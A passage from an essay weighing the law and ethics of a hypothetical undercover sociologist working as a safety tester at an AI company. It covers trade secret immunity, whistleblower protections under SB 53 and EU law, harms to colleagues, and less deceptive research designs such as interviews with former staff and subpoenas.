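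Trade secret law is narrower, since it covers only information that is valuable partly because competitors don't know it. A new way of training models would clearly qualify. A manager's decision to ignore a test result seems much less likely to qualify, although the result itself might.

Since 2016 the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given people some immunity from liability under trade secret law, which is set out in the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* chapter. It covers people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law", and those who include trade secrets in court filings made under seal. Employers have to mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements, or they lose the right to claim extra damages and legal fees from an employee they failed to tell.

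The immunity for confidential reports to officials doesn't cover a journal article, or a draft sent to a co-author, a peer reviewer or an ethics board. Even letting an independent reader check the article against the notes could break the law if the notes contained a trade secret. The word "solely" narrows the immunity further, because someone who shares notes mainly to improve an article has another purpose. The immunity also doesn't excuse getting into files without authorization.

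Criminal prosecution for an ordinary academic study looks unlikely, because the main offense requires intending to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, knowing that this will injure the owner. But the chapter also makes it a crime to obtain a trade secret by deception while knowing that this will benefit a foreign government, even without an economic motive. That offense carries up to 15 years in prison. A researcher at, or funded by, a foreign state university would have much more reason to worry.

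### Whom whistleblower laws protect

Suppose in the sixth month the sociologist sees a manager drop a test that the company's published safety framework says it will run. This is more than a research finding, and several laws might protect someone who reported it.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | To whom | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's general whistleblower law | Employees | Violations of law | Government agencies, or people at the company with authority over them or the problem | In force |
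| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic risks and breaches of the act | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a similar employee who can deal with the problem | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, contractors, trainees and former staff | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | The employer or authorities, and in some cases the public | AI Act breaches included from August 2, 2026, under the act's timetable |
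| Proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees, and in one version contractors | Violations and "substantial and specific" dangers | The employer or outside authorities | Still a bill in August 2026 |

SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The missing test would therefore probably breach the act, and the general California law lets any employee report such a breach to the government. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that employees can also report false statements about catastrophic risks, or a failure to report a critical safety incident.

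Reports about danger alone are harder to protect. Under the California Labor Code's *§ 1107.1* (2025), a covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The California Labor Code's *§ 1107* (2025) sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. LawAI notes that a risk to 49 people apparently wouldn't count. It is also unclear whether the law covers anyone who works on information security or only part of a safety team, though a tester like our sociologist has a good claim to be covered. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. LawAI adds that the law excludes contractors, who often do safety testing, and that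 the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation.

Some parts of the law are stronger. Companies can't use contracts to stop covered employees from making these reports. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to the person who reported. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But a sociologist's hidden research gives the company a separate reason for dismissal. It could say, perhaps truthfully, that it would have dismissed anyone it caught keeping secret notes on colleagues.

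These protections don't cover publication. LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure, even when danger is imminent. The sociologist could have legal protection for reporting the missing test to the attorney general but not for describing it in a journal.

The federal bill would help with less extreme dangers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain that the bill would protect people who disclose a substantial and specific danger even if no law has been broken. All three want stronger protections, and two of them also wrote the LawAI analysis, so the two articles aren't independent. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Whistleblowing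 Developments* (2025) points out that the bill doesn't offer whistleblowers a large financial reward. The bill would protect reports made inside the company and to outside authorities, so it is unlikely to protect a researcher who discloses a danger in a sociology journal.

The law already protects some other reports. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, forbids companies to use confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to it. This rule might cover a report that a company misled investors about its safety testing. But Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, says the commission has given less priority to enforcing the rule.

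EU law comes closest to protecting someone who publishes. If the sociologist worked in the company's Paris office, the directive could cover them whatever their motive for reporting. The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an online channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. Someone who reports a breach to the authorities and sees no appropriate action within the time limit, usually three months, can make it public and stay protected. They can go public immediately if they reasonably believe the breach poses an imminent or manifest danger to the public. LawAI notes that the directive, unlike SB 53, also protects family members. But it protects only disclosures that the person reasonably believes are necessary to reveal the breach. It might cover a page about the missing test, but not nine months of notes on how colleagues talked about deadlines.

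So the sociologist would have the same protection as any other employee when acting as a whistleblower, and almost none when acting as a researcher. Even a legally protected report may achieve nothing. In a survey that AIWI describes, none of the respondents from leading AI labs was confident that the government would understand their concerns or act on them, though people who answer a whistleblowing group's survey may be more doubtful than their colleagues.

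### Harms particular to AI companies

Colleagues who had nothing to do with the study might be the first to suffer. If details from a release meeting appeared in print, the company would look for whoever had leaked them. OpenAI reportedly has a tool that lists the staff with access to leaked information. Those who had complained most about safety would be obvious suspects. Signing the article would help, and the sociologist could clear colleagues by telling the company which observations were the sociologist's own. But suspicion could begin months before publication, if a manager noticed somebody was asking odd questions and guessed the wrong person.

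The discovery of an undercover researcher could also do lasting harm to safety, even if the study was meant to improve it. The company might become suspicious of every new employee who asked why a test had been dropped, although asking that is part of a safety tester's job. Managers might screen out applicants with a background in social science, or give each team less information about the others. Restricting information would hinder spies and undercover researchers, but it would also leave fewer employees able to notice a real problem.

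Field notes are more dangerous here than they were in Dalton's factories. A sociologist working as a tester would learn which requests get a model to help with a weapon or a cyberattack, sometimes before anyone has fixed the problem. Notes describing exactly how a model failed a test could help a criminal, and the sociologist would be keeping them at home, outside the company's security. The sociologist could leave out those details and record only decisions, noting that the model had failed a test for weapons knowledge and who wanted to release it anyway. This would protect the public, but readers couldn't judge whether the failure was serious.

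The sociologist would also look much like a spy to a security team, because both hide their purpose, take an interest in matters outside their own work and carry information home. The sociologist might prove otherwise by leaving a dated plan of the study with a lawyer before starting. The plan would help in court, but not when security staff first found the notes. A foreign-born researcher would probably find it harder to be believed, and so might foreign-born colleagues who had befriended the researcher.

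### What the public would gain

These harms have to be weighed against the public's interest in knowing whether safety tests affect what the company does. The company may refuse every open request to observe how it makes decisions, but a covert observer could hear the arguments before anyone wrote up the official reasons.

Suppose the company released three models during the sociologist's nine months there, and no test delayed any of them. The sociologist could still say very little about how often delays happen. If tests delayed half of all the company's releases, the chance of seeing no delay in three would be one in eight (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), assuming that the releases were independent. A single well-observed case of someone overruling a test would be much more valuable, but the ethics board would have to approve the deception before anyone could know whether such a case would occur.

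The argument that no other access exists is also weaker than it was in 2024. On December 4, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that the White House had given developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. It also described a draft bill, the SAFE AI Act, that would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before deployment. Congress may never pass the bill, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The evaluators also won't necessarily attend the meetings where executives discuss the test results. But a sociologist who claims that deception is the only way in would have to explain why the auditors or evaluators couldn't be asked to keep a record of those meetings.

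### Doing the study with less deception

The sociologist could take the same job openly. Before signing, they would negotiate a right to publish that gave the company thirty days to remove trade secrets and security details, but not findings. Colleagues would know about the study from the first day and could ask to stay out of the notes. The Common Rule requires researchers to minimize pressure on people to take part, so managers should not learn who refused. Some people would be more careful around the sociologist, at least at first. Comparing the gap between planned and actual release dates before and during the study would give a rough idea of whether the company had changed its behavior.

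The bigger problem is that few companies might agree to be studied, and those that did would probably have the least to hide. A study at such a company could still show how a good safety process works under pressure, and regulators could ask other companies why their own processes work differently.

The sociologist doesn't need the company's permission to interview people who have left. She or he could look for two or three former employees who worked on the same release and interview them separately. Interviewees could support their memories with their own calendars or messages they sent to friends at the time. They shouldn't bring company files, since the trade secret immunity doesn't cover giving these to a sociologist, and even talking could breach their agreements. Ali and colleagues found that many people refuse for that reason. But those who do take part can see a lawyer first and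 weigh the risk for themselves, which the twelve-person team in the covert study couldn't do. The sociologist could also cover several companies, instead of one, in nine months.

Compelled testimony reaches people who would never volunteer. Confidentiality agreements generally can't stop someone from answering a valid subpoena, and lying under oath is a crime. Rosie Campbell's testimony about OpenAI's safety review came from a trial, and the New York City Council used subpoenas to question two former AI researchers. A sociologist can't issue subpoenas, but could suggest questions to a legislature or regulator that can. However, witnesses answer only what somebody thinks to ask. "Did a test ever delay a release?" may get a careful yes or no. It is better to ask "What was planned for that Thursday, and who changed it?", but the questioner must already know that something happened that day.

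The interviews should therefore probably come first. Former staff can identify the releases worth asking about, and an auditor, regulator or court can then demand the calendar entries and messages. This is slower than going undercover and would miss many casual remarks, but it would give outsiders better evidence about any particular release than one person's notes.

Going undercover would be easiest to defend if former employees had described a specific, seriously dangerous practice, the company had refused open access, and the authorities had been told and done nothing. Even then, nine months of general observation would be hard to justify. A reporter with a lawyer and an editor could look for that one practice over a few weeks, as ABC's reporters did, and would have to deceive fewer people for less time.
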